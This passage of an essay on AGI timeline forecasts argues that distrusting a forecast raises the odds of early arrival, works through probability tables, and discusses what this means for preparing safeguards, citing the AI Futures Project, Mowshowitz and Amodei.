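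### Doubt makes early dates more likely too

Doubting a forecast that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2032 is mostly a reason to expect it later, because the range starts almost immediately and leaves hardly any earlier dates. People who distrust AGI forecasts usually draw the same conclusion about any range, but if a range starts later, AGI could also arrive before it.

Suppose that in January 2027 a cautious forecaster's best guess is that AGI is 14 years away, with an 80% range found by dividing and multiplying that wait by two. The range is then 7 to 28 years, or 2034 to 2055. If such ranges hold the truth only about half the time, a reader can correct for this by doubling the range's width on a logarithmic scale, which means dividing and multiplying by four instead of two. The best guess stays at 2041.

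| AGI arrives | Original forecast | After widening |
|---|---|---|
| before mid-2030 | 0.5% | 10% |
| before 2034 | 10% | 26% |
| between 2034 and 2055 | 80% | 48% |
| after 2055, or never | 10% | 26% |

The reader's estimate of the chance of AGI in the next three and a half years has risen about twentyfold because the reader no longer believes the forecaster could rule it out, not because the reader has any new reason to expect AGI soon.

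The table assumes that errors in the two directions are equally likely. In old technology forecasts, more events arrived late than early. If those forecasts are a better guide, most of the added doubt belongs after 2055. If three-quarters of the misses are late, the chance of AGI before 2034 is 13%, not much more than the original 10%. Recent forecasts about mathematics and language would justify a larger share of early misses, so a chance between 13% and 26% seems reasonable.

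The late end of a date range is also more uncertain. The AI Futures Project points out that its own uncertainty may grow if AGI starts to look further away, because the probability spreads over more later years.

For people who must prepare for AGI, the chance that it arrives early can matter more than the best guess of when it will arrive. Suppose a government could have safeguards ready by mid-2030, and they would be useful only if AGI had arrived by then. If the chance of that is 0.5%, the safeguards are worth buying if they would prevent harm about 200 times their cost. If the chance is 10%, preventing harm ten times their cost is enough. An official who dismissed the cautious forecaster as overconfident would be wrong to treat that as a reason to wait.

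An early forecast can still matter after it is discounted. If 50% is the middle of Lifland and colleagues' figures for AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028, and a broad forecast gives 3%, weighting the two equally gives about 27%. This is roughly half the group's figure, but few people would treat a 27% chance of such a change within 13 months as negligible.

Preparing only for the early dates would also be a mistake. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when the crucial events take longer. A laboratory that moved all its safety staff to work that produces results within a year would be poorly prepared if AGI came in 2035. A pension fund that stopped investing for the 2050s would take a similar risk.

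Preparation can also change the date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. If companies or governments slow development, AGI may arrive after 2032 even if the forecaster was right about what was technically possible. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as it can, so a planner also has to estimate how likely that is. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent AGI before 2033, a 50% chance of AGI by then without a slowdown becomes 35% overall.
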